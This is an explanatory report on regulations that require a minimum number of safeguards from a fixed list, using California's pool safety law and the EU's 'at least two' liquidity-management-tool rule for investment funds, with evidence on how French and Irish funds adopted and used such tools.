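# Required minimum sets of safeguards chosen from a fixed list, compared with free choice of safeguards

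## What is a rule that says "choose at least two from this list"?

A menu rule requires at least a stated number of measures from a defined list and lets the regulated party decide which ones to use and whether to do more. The usual alternative is free choice, where the regulated party selects its own safeguards, normally under a general duty to manage risk adequately. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a harm, reduce it or detect it in time. Menu rules exist in building codes, farming, payments and health care, and the European Union now has one for investment funds. California has a fairly simple one for home swimming pools.

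Under *Section 115922* of the California Health and Safety Code (2024), anyone who builds or remodels a pool or spa at a private single-family home must equip it with at least two of these seven features:

- an enclosure that isolates the pool from the house
- removable mesh fencing with a self-closing, self-latching gate that can take a lock
- a safety cover, manual or powered, that meets a named technical standard
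- exit alarms on the doors and windows that lead straight to the pool
- self-closing, self-latching devices on the doors that lead straight to the pool, with the release at least 54 inches above the floor
- an alarm in the pool that sounds when someone enters the water
- any other means of protection at least as good as one of the above, if an approved laboratory has verified it

California's original Pool Safety Act, which took effect in 1997, required at least one safety feature from a shorter list. The legislature added mesh fencing and pool alarms to the list in 2006, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 442* (2017) raised the minimum to two. The California Senate Committee on Housing's *SB 552* (2024), an analysis of a later amendment, explains that the minimum was raised because any single feature can break or be out of action. Batteries run down, latches fail, pool alarms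 have a "sleep" mode for when the family is swimming, and people take down removable fences and forget to put them back.

A rule that accepts any two features treats them as interchangeable, but the evidence on fencing suggests that some barriers protect children much better than others. Cochrane's *Fencing which completely encloses all sides of a swimming pool*, a review of studies published up to 2006, compared isolation fencing, which surrounds only the pool, with fencing around the whole property, which leaves the pool open to anyone coming from the house. The odds of a child drowning with isolation fencing were about a sixth of the odds with property fencing (odds ratio 0.17, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.44). Access from the house matters because many of the children start there. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Pool Dangers and Drowning Prevention* cites a federal study of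 drownings among children aged four and under in Arizona, California and Florida, in which 46% of the children were last seen inside their home.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Cochrane's reviewers found three case-control studies and no trials, and families who fence off the pool itself may be more careful in other ways. *Childhood Drowning* (Stevenson, Rimajova and colleagues, 2003) reviewed coroners' records in Western Australia and found a much smaller difference, with a drowning rate 1.78 times as high for three-sided fencing as for four-sided. Both found a lower risk of drowning with four-sided fencing. Western Australia has required a barrier between house and pool at all new home pools since November 2001, according to Royal Life Saving WA's *Celebrating 20 years of saving little lives in WA*.

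In California the two kinds of fence can earn the same credit. A handout from the city of La Cañada Flintridge, *Swimming Pool Drowning Prevention Safety Features Measure* (2020), shows that a fence at the property line, together with alarms or self-closing latches on the house doors, counts as one feature, and so does a fence all round the pool. The door devices presumably close some of the gap in protection, but Cochrane compared only fences, so its figures don't show how much. Ashraf, Zia and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of interventions to prevent drowning among children under age 20 years*, graded pool fencing "effective" and door barriers only "emerging", meaning that they still need research. The American Academy of Pediatrics regards alarms and covers as extra layers that cannot replace a fence, and warns that a small child may not make enough waves to set off a pool alarm.

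Yet a household can comply with the state law by having latches on its doors and an alarm in the pool, but not by having only a well-built isolation fence, even though the fence is the best-supported measure on the list.

### The range of designs

A menu rule is one of several ways to divide the choice of safeguards between a regulator and the people it regulates.

| Design | What the regulator settles | Example |
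|---|---|---|
| One prescribed set for all | Every required measure | Western Australia requires an isolating barrier at every new home pool |
| Menu rule | The list and the minimum number | California requires two of seven pool safety features |
| Comply or explain | A default set, which a party may depart from if it gives its reasons | Companies under the UK Corporate Governance Code follow its provisions or explain why they have not |
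| Free choice under a general duty | The duty alone | British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" |
| Outcome target | The result | A power station must keep its sulphur emissions under a limit, by whatever method it likes |

Each design, from the prescribed set to the general duty, gives the regulated party more choice of means than the one before. An outcome target differs because it specifies the result and leaves the means open, though it can still be very demanding.

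The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study of regulation in fields such as pipelines and offshore oil, classifies a regulation first by whether it commands a means or an end, and then by whether it targets one contributor to the problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation who uses the same four categories, gives an order to install a hazard sign in a certain colour scheme as an example of a micro-level command about means. California's pool features belong in that category too, since each is a specific device that blocks or detects one route into the water. A duty to study one's own risks and choose safeguards accordingly would fall under macro-level means, which regulators usually call "management-based". A menu rule that includes such a duty therefore falls into both categories.

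The National Academies committee found that real regimes often mix designs. It also said that claims about each type's merits are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking, so the name of a design is weak evidence of how well it will work.

### The parts of a menu rule

Each safeguard on the list needs a specification before it can be counted. For a pool enclosure, *Section 115923* of the California Health and Safety Code (2024) sets a minimum height of 60 inches and requires gates that open away from the pool and close and latch by themselves. Rule-makers also have to decide what belongs on the list, sometimes with little evidence. An early version of the 2024 amendment would have removed manual pool covers, on the argument that children can slip under the edges, but the law as passed accepts both manual and automatic covers. The Senate committee's analysis estimated that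 a manual cover costs $500 to $5,000 and an automatic one $10,000 to $20,000, and reported no specific data showing that automatic covers prevent more drownings.

A minimum number raises the question of which combinations should count. Before 2025 a homeowner could meet the two-feature requirement by fitting an alarm and a self-closing latch to the same door. If that door stuck ajar, both were useless. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. A homeowner could also put the alarm on one door and the latch on another, which left each door with a single layer of protection. The amendment ruled out both arrangements, along with the pairing of a pool cover and a pool alarm. This is close to a category requirement, a condition that the chosen items come from different groups on the list. It is mild, because the amendment removes only two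 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven features, and eight of the remaining 19 include neither an enclosure nor mesh fencing.

Unlike the European fund rule, California's pool law has no suitability duty, so owners don't have to choose features that fit their particular house or be able to show that they do. A family whose toddler can crawl to the pool through a dog flap can comply with the law by fitting latches to the doors and putting an alarm in the water.

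The last item on California's list is an equivalence clause, a provision that admits an unlisted measure if someone shows that it protects at least as well as the listed ones. The clause allows better devices invented after the legislature wrote the list. To qualify, a device needs a laboratory's verification and a label.

Under *California Health and Safety Code section 115924*, a pool builder must tell the customer what the law requires. When a house with a pool changes owners, the home inspector's report must list the safety features present and state plainly if there are fewer than two. A local building official inspects the features at the end of construction, before giving final approval, but section 115922 does not provide for a later visit.

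### Rules, standards and the mixture

Legal theorists sort commands into rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing, with lawmakers deciding what a rule requires before people act and an adjudicator deciding what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards whether the driver's speed was excessive.

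Rules typically take more work to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because each person must guess how an adjudicator will see the matter, and the adjudicator must then work it out. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how often the situation recurs. If a precise pool rule takes 2,000 more hours of expert work to write than the phrase "take reasonable precautions", and saves each household and its inspector four hours between them, it will have saved as much time as it took to write after 500 pools. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

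Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, which helps with the fencing problem. California's requirement of two features is a crude rule, but the legislature could refine it without leaving anything to later judgement, for instance by counting an isolation fence as two features.

A menu rule mixes the two forms. The list and the number are fixed in advance, so a homeowner and an inspector can both check compliance by counting and get the same answer. A suitability duty is a standard, as is any general duty to go beyond the minimum where the risk calls for it. Whether a choice was good enough depends on the case, and a regulator or court may decide that only after something has gone wrong. Equivalence clauses fall in between. California's requires a judgement about each new device, but the laboratory makes it before anyone relies on the device.

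Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, argue that the old division misses a third form, the catalog, which joins a specific list to a residual category. Their example is a ban on leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked car. A court may extend the ban to hamsters, which people keep much as they keep dogs and cats, but not to alligators. A menu rule with an equivalence clause is similar, but under that clause an unlisted safeguard qualifies by how well it protects, even if it bears little resemblance to the listed ones. A catalog also applies to everything on it, whereas a menu requires only some of its items, which is why the choice among them matters so much.

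### Telling a working control from paperwork

Counting features shows whether someone has met the letter of the rule. To judge whether the features do any good, we also need to know whether the party really adopted each measure, whether it operated when needed, and whether it reduced harm. An effective control is a safeguard that passes all three tests. Checklist compliance is meeting the letter of a requirement with measures that do little to reduce the risk.

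Computer security has a similar test. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security control assessment* as finding out how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Sociologists call such failures decoupling. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes an organisation that does not follow its own policy from one that follows it but still misses the goal because the policy was the wrong one. An inspector who checks only whether people follow procedures will catch only the first kind of failure.

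For pools, the building official checks whether the required safeguards are in place on the day of the visit. Finding out whether the alarm has a working battery three years later takes repeat inspections, or an investigation after an accident.

When California tightened the law again in 2024, it could not tell whether one barrier or two gave adequate protection, according to the Senate committee's analysis, because the state did not comprehensively track which safety features were present at pools where children drowned. A falling death rate would not show that the two-feature requirement worked. The US rate of fatal childhood drowning dropped from 2.68 per 100,000 in 1985 to 1.09 in 2018, the year the requirement took effect, so some further decline was likely whatever California did. A fair test would compare similar pools with one feature and with two. A 2022 law set up a pilot programme,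 running until 2029, to collect detailed data on childhood drownings.

Drownings are common enough to count, but the National Academies committee pointed out that a regulation's effect on rare catastrophes may never be provable. It suggested that regulators track near misses and other warning signs instead. The problem is acute with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the worst disasters that their safeguards should prevent have not happened yet. Those safeguards include tests for dangerous abilities before release, filters that block harmful requests, monitoring of what the models do, and security against theft of the models.

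## How does the European "at least two tools" rule for investment funds work?

Like California's pool law, the European Union's rule for investment funds requires at least two items from a list of seven. The EU rule also requires a fund to pick tools that suit its assets and investors. It addresses runs, in which investors hurry to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same.

The rule comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/927* (2024) and covers open-ended funds, which buy back investors' units on request, often on any working day. It is nearly identical for the two types of fund in EU law. UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities) are the standard funds for the general public and mostly hold listed shares and bonds. Alternative investment funds are all the others, including property, private equity and hedge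 funds. They held €6.8 trillion at the end of 2022, about 86% of it for professional investors.

### How a fund run starts

A fund that allows daily withdrawals promises cash faster than it can sell some of its assets at a good price. A corporate bond may have few buyers on a given day, and an office building can take months to sell. This mismatch matters when many investors withdraw at once. In calm times it hardly matters, because the money coming in covers much of the money going out.

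Suppose a fund has 100 units and €10,000 of assets, so each unit is worth €100. The holders of 20 units ask for their money back. To pay them €2,000, the fund has to sell assets, which costs it about €40 in brokers' fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the drop in price that its own sales cause. The departing investors receive their full €2,000, leaving about €7,960 for the other 80 units, or €99.50 each. The investors who stayed have lost about €0.50 a unit. Fund managers call this loss dilution.

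A fifty-cent loss gives investors little reason to leave. But the fund has probably sold whatever was easiest to sell, so meeting the next withdrawals will cost more. If investors redeem another 20 units at €99.50 and the sales now cost 4% instead of 2%, the remaining 60 units drop to about €98.17 each. An investor who sees this coming does best by leaving in the first group and worst by staying, even if they think the assets are perfectly sound, because the loss comes from other people's withdrawals. This first-mover advantage turns a bad week into a run. Hurried sales can also push down prices for every other fund that holds the same assets, so regulators worry about the wider market as well as the fund's own investors.

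A liquidity management tool (LMT) lets a fund charge for, limit or delay withdrawals when its assets are costly to sell. One such tool, swing pricing, lowers the fund's unit price on days of net withdrawals by a "swing factor" that reflects the cost of selling. Suppose a fund has 100 units worth €100 each, the swing factor is 2%, and investors withdraw 20 units. They leave at €98 per unit, so the fund owes them €1,960. It sells €2,000 of assets, loses €40 in selling costs and pays them the rest. The other 80 units still have €8,000 behind them, or €100 each, so investors gain nothing by leaving first.

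A redemption gate limits how much money can leave the fund at once, without changing the price. If the gate's threshold is 10% of the fund's value and the requests come to 20%, the manager may pay for half of each request, ten units in all, and defer the rest to the next dealing day. Those ten deferred units would then be about 11% of the remaining 90, so the manager could use the gate again and pay for nine. If the slower pace halves the selling costs to €20, the investors who stay still lose about €0.25 a unit, instead of €0.50.

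Another problem with gates is that investors who expect one to close have a reason to submit their requests early. In its *Report on amended guidelines on LMTs of UCITS and open-ended AIFs* (2025), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national market regulators, asks managers to prevent some investors from profiting from information about when a tool is likely to be used.

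### The seven tools, and two that don't count

The Directive lists nine tools, and seven of them count towards the minimum. The table applies each of the seven to the same 20 units. The last column gives the funds for which ESMA considers the tool most useful, or the features ESMA wants managers to look at.

| Tool | What happens to the 20 units | Where it fits, according to ESMA |
|---|---|---|
| Redemption gate | The fund pays for part of each request now, then defers or cancels the rest | All funds, especially those with a few large investors or hard-to-sell assets |
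| Extension of notice periods | Investors have to ask earlier, say ten days ahead instead of one | Property and private equity funds, and funds whose assets become hard to sell under stress |
| Redemption fee | The leavers pay the fund a fee within a range known in advance | Funds with predictable selling costs, such as notary fees on property |
| Swing pricing | Everyone who deals that day does so at €98 | Funds whose assets trade actively, with fresh data on trading costs |
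| Dual pricing | Leavers get less than €100, while newcomers pay more | Funds whose costs come mainly from the gap between buying and selling prices |
| Anti-dilution levy | The leavers get €100 a unit minus a charge for the cost of selling | Funds with a few large investors, heavy flows in and out, or less liquid assets |
| Redemption in kind | The leavers receive €2,000 of the fund's assets instead of cash | Depends on the fund's structure, its investors and its types of asset |

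Gates and longer notice periods are quantity-based tools, which limit or delay withdrawals. The fee, the levy and the two pricing methods are price-based tools, which make investors who leave bear the cost of selling assets. The EU term for these price-based tools is "anti-dilution tools".

Redemption in kind belongs to neither group. The fund gives departing investors assets instead of cash, so it has no selling costs to share out, but the investors must find buyers themselves. Because this doesn't suit ordinary savers, the Directive allows it only for professional investors. Each must normally receive a proportional share of everything the fund holds, so the manager can't hand over only the best or worst assets. This requirement doesn't apply to funds sold only to professionals or to exchange-traded funds that copy an index.

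The four price-based tools look alike in the table because they do almost the same thing when investors are only leaving. They differ once newcomers arrive. Suppose new investors buy five new units on the day the 20 leave. With swing pricing, the newcomers also pay €98, since everyone gets the same price. This costs the remaining investors nothing, because the newcomers' cash reduces the amount the fund has to sell. With a levy, the newcomers would pay the full €100, and with dual pricing somewhat more.

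How much a price-based tool protects investors depends heavily on which costs the fund counts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/466* (2026), which sets technical standards for UCITS, requires funds to include explicit costs, such as brokerage fees and taxes. Implicit costs are mainly the gap between buying and selling prices and the effect of the fund's own sales on the market. Funds have to include these only "where appropriate" to their investment strategy, and on a best-effort basis.

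Suppose that only €5 of the €40 in the example is explicit. A fund that counted only explicit costs would set its swing factor at 0.25% and pay departing investors €99.75 a unit. The remaining investors would lose about €0.44 a unit instead of €0.50, so swing pricing would barely protect them. ESMA had wanted managers to include both explicit and implicit costs, but changed its guidelines in December 2025 to match the Commission's standards. Fund managers had objected that implicit costs are hard to estimate and that the data may not exist. The objection is fair, but implicit costs rise in a crisis, while the Commission defines explicit costs as stable.

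A fund may also choose to swing its price only when net withdrawals pass a threshold, which managers call partial swing. Withdrawals below the threshold still dilute the remaining investors.

Suspensions and side pockets are the two tools that don't count toward the minimum. A suspension temporarily stops investors from buying or redeeming the fund's units. A side pocket separates troubled assets, such as securities that nobody may trade because of sanctions, from the rest so that investors can go on dealing in the healthy part. In one version, a UCITS moves its healthy assets to a new fund, while the original fund keeps the troubled ones, closes and goes into liquidation. Each investor gets a proportional share of both funds.

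The European Parliament and Council made suspensions and side pockets available to every open-ended fund without the fund having to select them. Funds may use them only in exceptional cases and where investors' interests justify it. These tools do not count toward the minimum of two, which would mean little if they did. Suspension was already available to UCITS in every member state before the reform, so every UCITS would have started with one of its two tools. A fund could also have met the minimum with emergency tools alone, leaving it with no tool to use in an ordinary bad month.

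### What a fund has to do

A fund must select at least two appropriate tools from the seven, after assessing whether they suit its investment strategy, the liquidity of its assets and liabilities, and its withdrawal terms. It then writes the tools into its fund rules or founding documents. A money market fund, which holds very short-term debt and has its own EU regulation, may select just one.

The Directive does not allow a fund to select only swing pricing and dual pricing (points 5 and 6 on the list), but a fund can have both if it adds a third tool. The recitals, where EU legislators set out their reasons, don't explain this restriction, but the two tools are similar in that both build the cost of dealing into the unit price. The other 20 of the 21 possible pairs are allowed, including a redemption fee with an anti-dilution levy, even though both are charges on people who leave the fund.

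Unlike California's pool law, the Directive has no equivalence clause. Managers may use unlisted measures as extras, but these don't count towards the required two. The Commission's standards explicitly exclude the "soft closure", in which a fund refuses new money but keeps paying investors who leave, because it does nothing to relieve pressure from withdrawals. However, the Directive widened the choice for many managers by obliging member states to make all nine tools available, where previously the selection varied by country. Most respondents who commented on dual pricing told ESMA that funds in their countries did not use it or were not allowed to.

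Selecting a tool does not commit a fund to using it. Even when withdrawals pass a gate's threshold, the manager may pay everyone in full. The fund must have detailed policies and operational arrangements for switching each tool on and off, and must send its selection and those policies to its national regulator. The Directive's article on selection does not require the regulator to approve the choice.

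A fund must notify its regulator of a suspension without delay, and of a side pocket within a reasonable time before it starts. It must report its use of the seven selected tools only when that use falls outside the ordinary course of business foreseen in its rules, so a fund that swings its price every day does not have to send a daily notice. In exceptional circumstances, a regulator can order a UCITS to suspend dealing or to reopen. This power does not cover the seven selected tools, so the fund decides whether to use a gate or a levy.

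ESMA's guidelines try to give the suitability duty some content. Managers should weigh all relevant factors, including at least these eight:

- the fund's legal structure
- its investment strategy
- its dealing terms, such as notice periods and how often investors can withdraw
- the liquidity of its assets and the demands for cash it may face, in normal and stressed markets
- the results of its liquidity stress tests
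- who its investors are
- how it distributes its units
- operational obstacles to particular tools

The list rules out very little by itself, but it connects to the advice on each tool. A property fund whose assets rarely have a current market price will struggle to use swing pricing, and ESMA suggests a redemption fee for such funds. A fund with three large investors, any of whom could leave at short notice, has good reason to choose a levy or a gate. ESMA also encourages managers to select more than two tools.

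Managers must also be able to show their regulator, on request, that how they activate and calibrate their tools serves investors' interests and suits the fund. The guideline on this point does not cover their initial choice of tools. A regulator could presumably ask about that too, since the Directive requires managers to assess suitability, but ESMA has not specified what evidence managers should be able to produce.

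### The dispute over one tool of each type

ESMA consulted on draft guidelines between July and October 2024 and received 33 responses, according to its *Final Report Guidelines on LMTs of UCITS and open-ended AIFs* (2025). The responses came from asset managers, industry associations, one consumer association and one public authority. The draft asked managers to consider, where appropriate, the merit of having at least one quantity-based and one price-based tool among their two. This is a weak form of category requirement, because a manager who considers the idea and rejects it has still followed the guideline.

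Almost all respondents, including the consumer association, opposed the guideline. They argued that the Directive leaves the choice to the manager, who needs to be free to pick what suits the fund. One warned that a hard requirement would undermine the manager's responsibility for liquidity risk. Others pointed out that redemption in kind counts as one of the two required tools but fits neither type, so it was unclear how the guideline would apply to a fund that chose it.

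ESMA replied that funds need both price-based and quantity-based tools, and in general as many tools as possible, to cope with different market conditions. Its technical guidance contains a better argument. Price-based tools need an estimate of what it costs to sell assets, and ESMA warns that they become harder to use when trading dries up or nobody can value the assets. If a fund has chosen a redemption fee and a levy, both become harder to use for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure. A fund with a gate and a longer notice period can slow withdrawals, but the investors who stay still bear the cost of those withdrawals. Of the 20 pairs that the Directive allows, eight combine the two types, five are purely price-based, one is purely quantity-based, and six include redemption in kind.

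Mixing the types doesn't fully remove the shared weakness. A fund that uses a gate still has to pay some investors at some price, so ESMA considers gates less suitable when valuation is the problem and suggests suspension instead.

ESMA kept the guideline as something for managers to consider and added a reminder that the choice is theirs. Much of the opposition was to a binding rule, which ESMA had not proposed. The respondents were mostly firms that would have to comply, so the lopsided count is weak evidence about the merits. The consumer association's position is harder to explain by self-interest. The association made a similar point about gates, warning that one fixed threshold for all funds could be too low for some and too high for others.

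The law also limited what ESMA could put in its guidelines. The Directive requires ESMA to recognise in them that the fund or its manager has primary responsibility for liquidity risk. When the public authority proposed a minimum notice period of 12 months for funds with less liquid assets, ESMA answered that this went beyond the scope of guidelines and might need a change in the legislation. A binding requirement to have one tool of each type would probably have gone beyond that scope too.

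Three other groups of draft guidelines disappeared entirely:

- **Governance.** Managers would have had to write an LMT policy documenting the conditions for selecting, activating and calibrating their tools, and a separate plan around any suspension or side pocket. Most respondents found the contents of the policy too far-reaching and the plan burdensome. ESMA dropped both because the Directive already requires detailed policies.
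- **Disclosure.** Managers would have had to tell investors how they select, activate and calibrate their tools. Respondents supported transparency in principle but feared that sophisticated investors would use the details to time their withdrawals. ESMA decided that existing law already covered the subject.
- **Depositaries.** These are the institutions that safeguard a fund's assets and check on its manager. The draft asked them to verify that managers had documented procedures for their tools. ESMA concluded that it lacked a legal mandate for this, and that depositaries already had duties concerning risk management.

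The case for the deletions is strongest on disclosure. If a fund publishes the exact threshold for a gate, investors know when to rush to withdraw their money, and the Directive already makes funds describe the circumstances in which they may use their tools. The Directive only partly covers the deleted governance provisions. It requires policies for switching the tools on and off, but the draft would also have produced a written account of how the manager chose them. That account would have helped supervisors check whether a fund had matched its tools to its risks or simply picked the two cheapest.

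Price could well tempt a manager to choose the cheaper tools. One respondent gave the example of fund administrators charging about €500 a year for a gate and €3,000 for swing pricing. ESMA received no data from which to quantify the costs and benefits of its guidelines, so its assessment is entirely qualitative.

ESMA also gave up several restrictions. It removed a guideline against routinely using gates in funds for retail investors, and another against using certain price-based tools at the same time. It decided against fixed thresholds for gates, after asking whether 5% of a fund's value in a day and 10% in a week would suit funds that deal daily. It kept a warning that managers should not use the tools to make up for a badly structured fund or poor investment decisions. If a fund offers daily withdrawals from a portfolio of office buildings, for example, the obvious remedy is to offer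 withdrawals less often, not to add a gate or a levy.

### Dates and national differences

Member states had to apply the directive through national law from 16 April 2026. The Commission's technical standards and ESMA's guidelines apply to new funds from the same day. Funds that already existed have until 16 April 2027 to meet both, although they may opt in to the standards earlier.

The extra year applies only to the detailed characteristics of the tools and ESMA's advice. The duty to select two tools comes from the Directive, which gives existing funds no such grace period. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, follows that timetable. Its *Communication to the investment fund industry* (2026) gives 16 April 2026 as the date from which funds must select at least two tools, under a national law of 3 March.

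The technical standards differ slightly between UCITS and alternative funds. A gate on a UCITS must have its threshold set for the whole fund. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/465* (2026), which covers alternative funds, also permits a threshold for each investor, such as a percentage of that investor's holding. ESMA recommends considering investor-level thresholds for funds with no retail investors and only a few professional ones, because a single large withdrawal can cause most of the harm in those funds.

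National regulators must either comply with the guidelines or explain why they don't. ESMA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2026) shows that by 21 July 2026 the regulators of 16 member states, including Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, had reported that they complied. The other 11 reported that they intended to comply. France, Belgium and Poland were waiting for national legislation or regulation, and Italy gave 31 December 2026 as its date for complying. Spain had not yet turned the Directive into national law either, but its regulator reported compliance because it was applying the guidelines by interpreting existing law.

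The table lists what regulators reported about their own compliance, and "complies" covers a range of arrangements. Luxembourg adopted the guidelines in a circular, Ireland's central bank published a notice of what it expects from funds, and Denmark's regulator pointed to existing legislation and its ongoing supervision. Funds don't have to report whether they follow the guidelines, so the table doesn't show what managers have done.

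Regulators also collect that information differently. Luxembourg's online procedure has one module for the tools a fund selects and, as the CSSF announced in April, another for their activation. The Dutch regulator expects to collect the selections later, according to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 4 2026* (2026), the bank's digest of regulatory news. The Directive will require regular reports on each UCITS's current tools and every activation, but member states don't have to apply this requirement until 16 April 2027.

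## What did funds do when left to choose, and do the tools work?

Before April 2026, EU law did not require funds to select any of the seven tools, so managers were free to choose. In France, most funds had none of them for years. In Ireland, most funds had at least two, but only about a third used any.

### Slow adoption in France

French funds have had legal access to the full range of standard tools since 2016, but a fund must write a tool into its documents before using it. Few did so at first. Darpeix, Rispal and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing funds' adoption of liquidity management tools*, report that gates covered 2% of French funds' net assets at the end of 2017 and 11% in 2022. They attribute the delay to reluctant institutional investors and a "stigma" effect. A fund that adds a gate when its rivals have none may look as if it expects trouble.

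Managers in other countries seem to have had similar worries. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, reviewed what came of its 2017 recommendations on open-ended funds. FSB (2022) lists cost, competition, reputation and operational hurdles as possible reasons why managers left tools out of their documents or didn't use them.

Adoption of the tools rose fast after the French markets regulator, the AMF, made three changes in 2022 and 2023. For a transitional period, it let funds add gates without offering investors a free exit. It relaxed the conditions for introducing anti-dilution levies to match those for swing pricing. It also required any fund still without a gate on 31 December 2023 to say so in its prospectus and justify the decision to the AMF.

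| Share of assets covered | 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, general-purpose open-ended funds | 17% | 66% |
| Swing pricing, general-purpose open-ended funds | 23% | 45% |
| Gates, all French funds | 11% | 28% |

The jump from 17% to 66% happened under an AMF comply-or-explain rule, not a mandate, so a fund could refuse if it gave its reasons. At the same time, the AMF temporarily lifted the requirement to offer investors a free exit when adding a gate, which gave managers good reason to add one before the transitional period ended. These figures don't let us separate the effect of easier adoption from the effect of having to explain.

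Managers could also anticipate the EU rule. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2021, and the French asset managers' association, AFG (2022), cited the proposal in its response to an AMF consultation on encouraging gates. The spread of swing pricing is weak evidence that something besides the AMF's policy influenced managers. Its coverage among general-purpose funds nearly doubled in a year, although none of the three changes made it easier to adopt or required anyone to explain its absence. But some managers may have added it simply because they were already rewriting their documents to include a gate.

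The French case is decent evidence that adoption can stay low for years under free choice and that a regulator can raise it quickly without a strict requirement. It is weak evidence about what a strict requirement would add.

This evidence is also about what fund documents allow. For an earlier count, the AMF's *Présentation et recensement des outils de gestion de la liquidité* (2021), the regulator and the Banque de France searched fund prospectuses. A prospectus shows that a fund may use a gate, but not that anyone could operate it when it was needed. In March 2026, Darpeix and colleagues wrote that custodians and other back-office firms still needed manual procedures to activate certain tools. Those firms were building software to speed this up.

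### Irish funds had the tools but seldom used them

Gates were far more common in Ireland. Dunne, Emter and colleagues (2023), in *Financial fragility in open-ended mutual funds*, show that about 65% of Irish funds reported having one in December 2018, and 72% two years later. The French figures measure assets and these count funds, but that can't explain so large a difference. Managers in both countries could have adopted gates, so local habit and investors' expectations probably mattered a good deal. A gate also carries little stigma where most funds have one.

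In July 2024 the Central Bank of Ireland surveyed the country's funds about 2022 and 2023. It excluded money market funds, exchange-traded funds and funds that aren't open-ended, which left 3,823 funds with about €1.86 trillion of assets. Of these, 83% had at least two of the tools on the EU list. The true share may be higher, because the bank had no data on which funds could use dual pricing or longer notice periods.

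Only 35% of the funds used any tool in those two years. Nearly all of that use involved price-based tools, and less than 1% of funds used a quantity-based one.

| Tool | Funds that had it | Funds that used it | Use among funds that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing pricing | 26% | 20% | 74% |
| Anti-dilution levy | 64% | 9% | 14% |
| Redemption fee | 28% | Few | Low |
| Dual pricing | No data | 5% | No data |

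An unused gate may still be useful, because gates are for emergencies and a fund that faced no rush of withdrawals had no reason to close one. This is a weaker explanation for unused levies, which managers can charge in ordinary times too. The survey period also included Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the turmoil in UK government bonds and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank looked at those weeks in a follow-up survey of 909 funds that had used swing pricing or a levy at least twice. Funds that swing their price only above a threshold did so about two and a half times as often in the stressed weeks as over the whole period. The use of levies rose by only 22%.

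The difference between swing pricing and levies matters for any rule that counts tools. Each counts as one tool, but Irish funds with swing pricing were about five times as likely to use it as those with a levy were to charge it. A levy may be easier than swing pricing to include in a prospectus and then leave unused.

Use also varied with the gap between how quickly investors could leave and how quickly the fund could sell its assets. Funds with a slight mismatch used price-based tools more than average. Funds with the largest mismatch used them least, although they are the most vulnerable to a run. The Central Bank suggests that quantity-based tools may suit such funds better. But hardly any fund used those either, so most of the funds with the largest mismatch must have used no tool during the two years. Some may have had few withdrawals. Real estate funds fit the pattern, as 64% had a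 price-based tool and 8% used one.

The Central Bank found that managers chose tools mainly to standardise across all the funds their company runs, and that the type of asset mattered less. Many companies used only swing pricing, or only levies, for all their funds. The bank thinks this may be because their systems are limited, they believe one tool is more efficient, or they want simple governance.

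Standardising may be reasonable. A company that runs one tool well may protect its investors better than one that runs four badly, and staff who swing the price of 30 funds every week will know what to do in a crisis. But standardising fits poorly with the EU's suitability duty.

The survey's weakest results concern how managers calculated the charge. Of the 909 funds in the follow-up, 85% included the gap between buying and selling prices, but only 16% included a specific estimate of market impact, the amount by which the fund's own sales push prices down. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, advises managers to include any significant market impact, but it published that guidance in December 2023, at the end of the survey period, so the 16% reflects what funds did before the guidance. The share was higher but still under half among funds where market impact matters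 more, at 42% of high-yield bond funds and 49% of funds that hold a broad mix of bonds.

If Ireland had applied a bare two-tool minimum in 2023, at most 17% of the funds, or about 650, would have had to change anything. At least 48% of all the funds had two listed tools and used none, and they would have passed. A fund whose levy ignored market impact would also have passed. The minimum would have been of some use because it would have required funds with fewer than two listed tools to add more, and it would have had a larger effect in France, where adoption was lower. But the Irish funds differed mainly in whether they used their tools, how they set them and whether the tools suited the fund, and a count of tools doesn't measure any of these.

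### Price-based tools and the incentive to run

The evidence on whether the tools work is best for price-based ones. Some of it comes from March 2020, when the pandemic set off a worldwide run on funds and investors withdrew a net €72 billion from Irish funds.

In the latest version of their paper, Dunne, Emter and colleagues (2024) study 521 Irish funds that held corporate bonds. They compare funds that had only quantity-based tools with funds that also had fees or levies, which in the Irish data include swing pricing. They use difference-in-differences, which compares how withdrawals changed in each group when the crisis hit in March 2020. A fund that always has larger withdrawals than others doesn't distort the result, because the method measures the change.

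Funds with a fee or levy had net outflows that were lower by 5% of total assets, in a month when the average outflow was about 3%. Fewer investors left and more joined. New investors in such a fund have less reason to worry about paying for other people's withdrawals. These funds also sold fewer of their hard-to-sell bonds, and the bonds they held in large amounts fell less in price, which suggests some benefit to the wider market.

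The effect was statistically significant only in funds whose investors had a history of reacting strongly to bad returns, which made up half the sample. We would expect this pattern if fees and levies work by removing the reward for leaving first.

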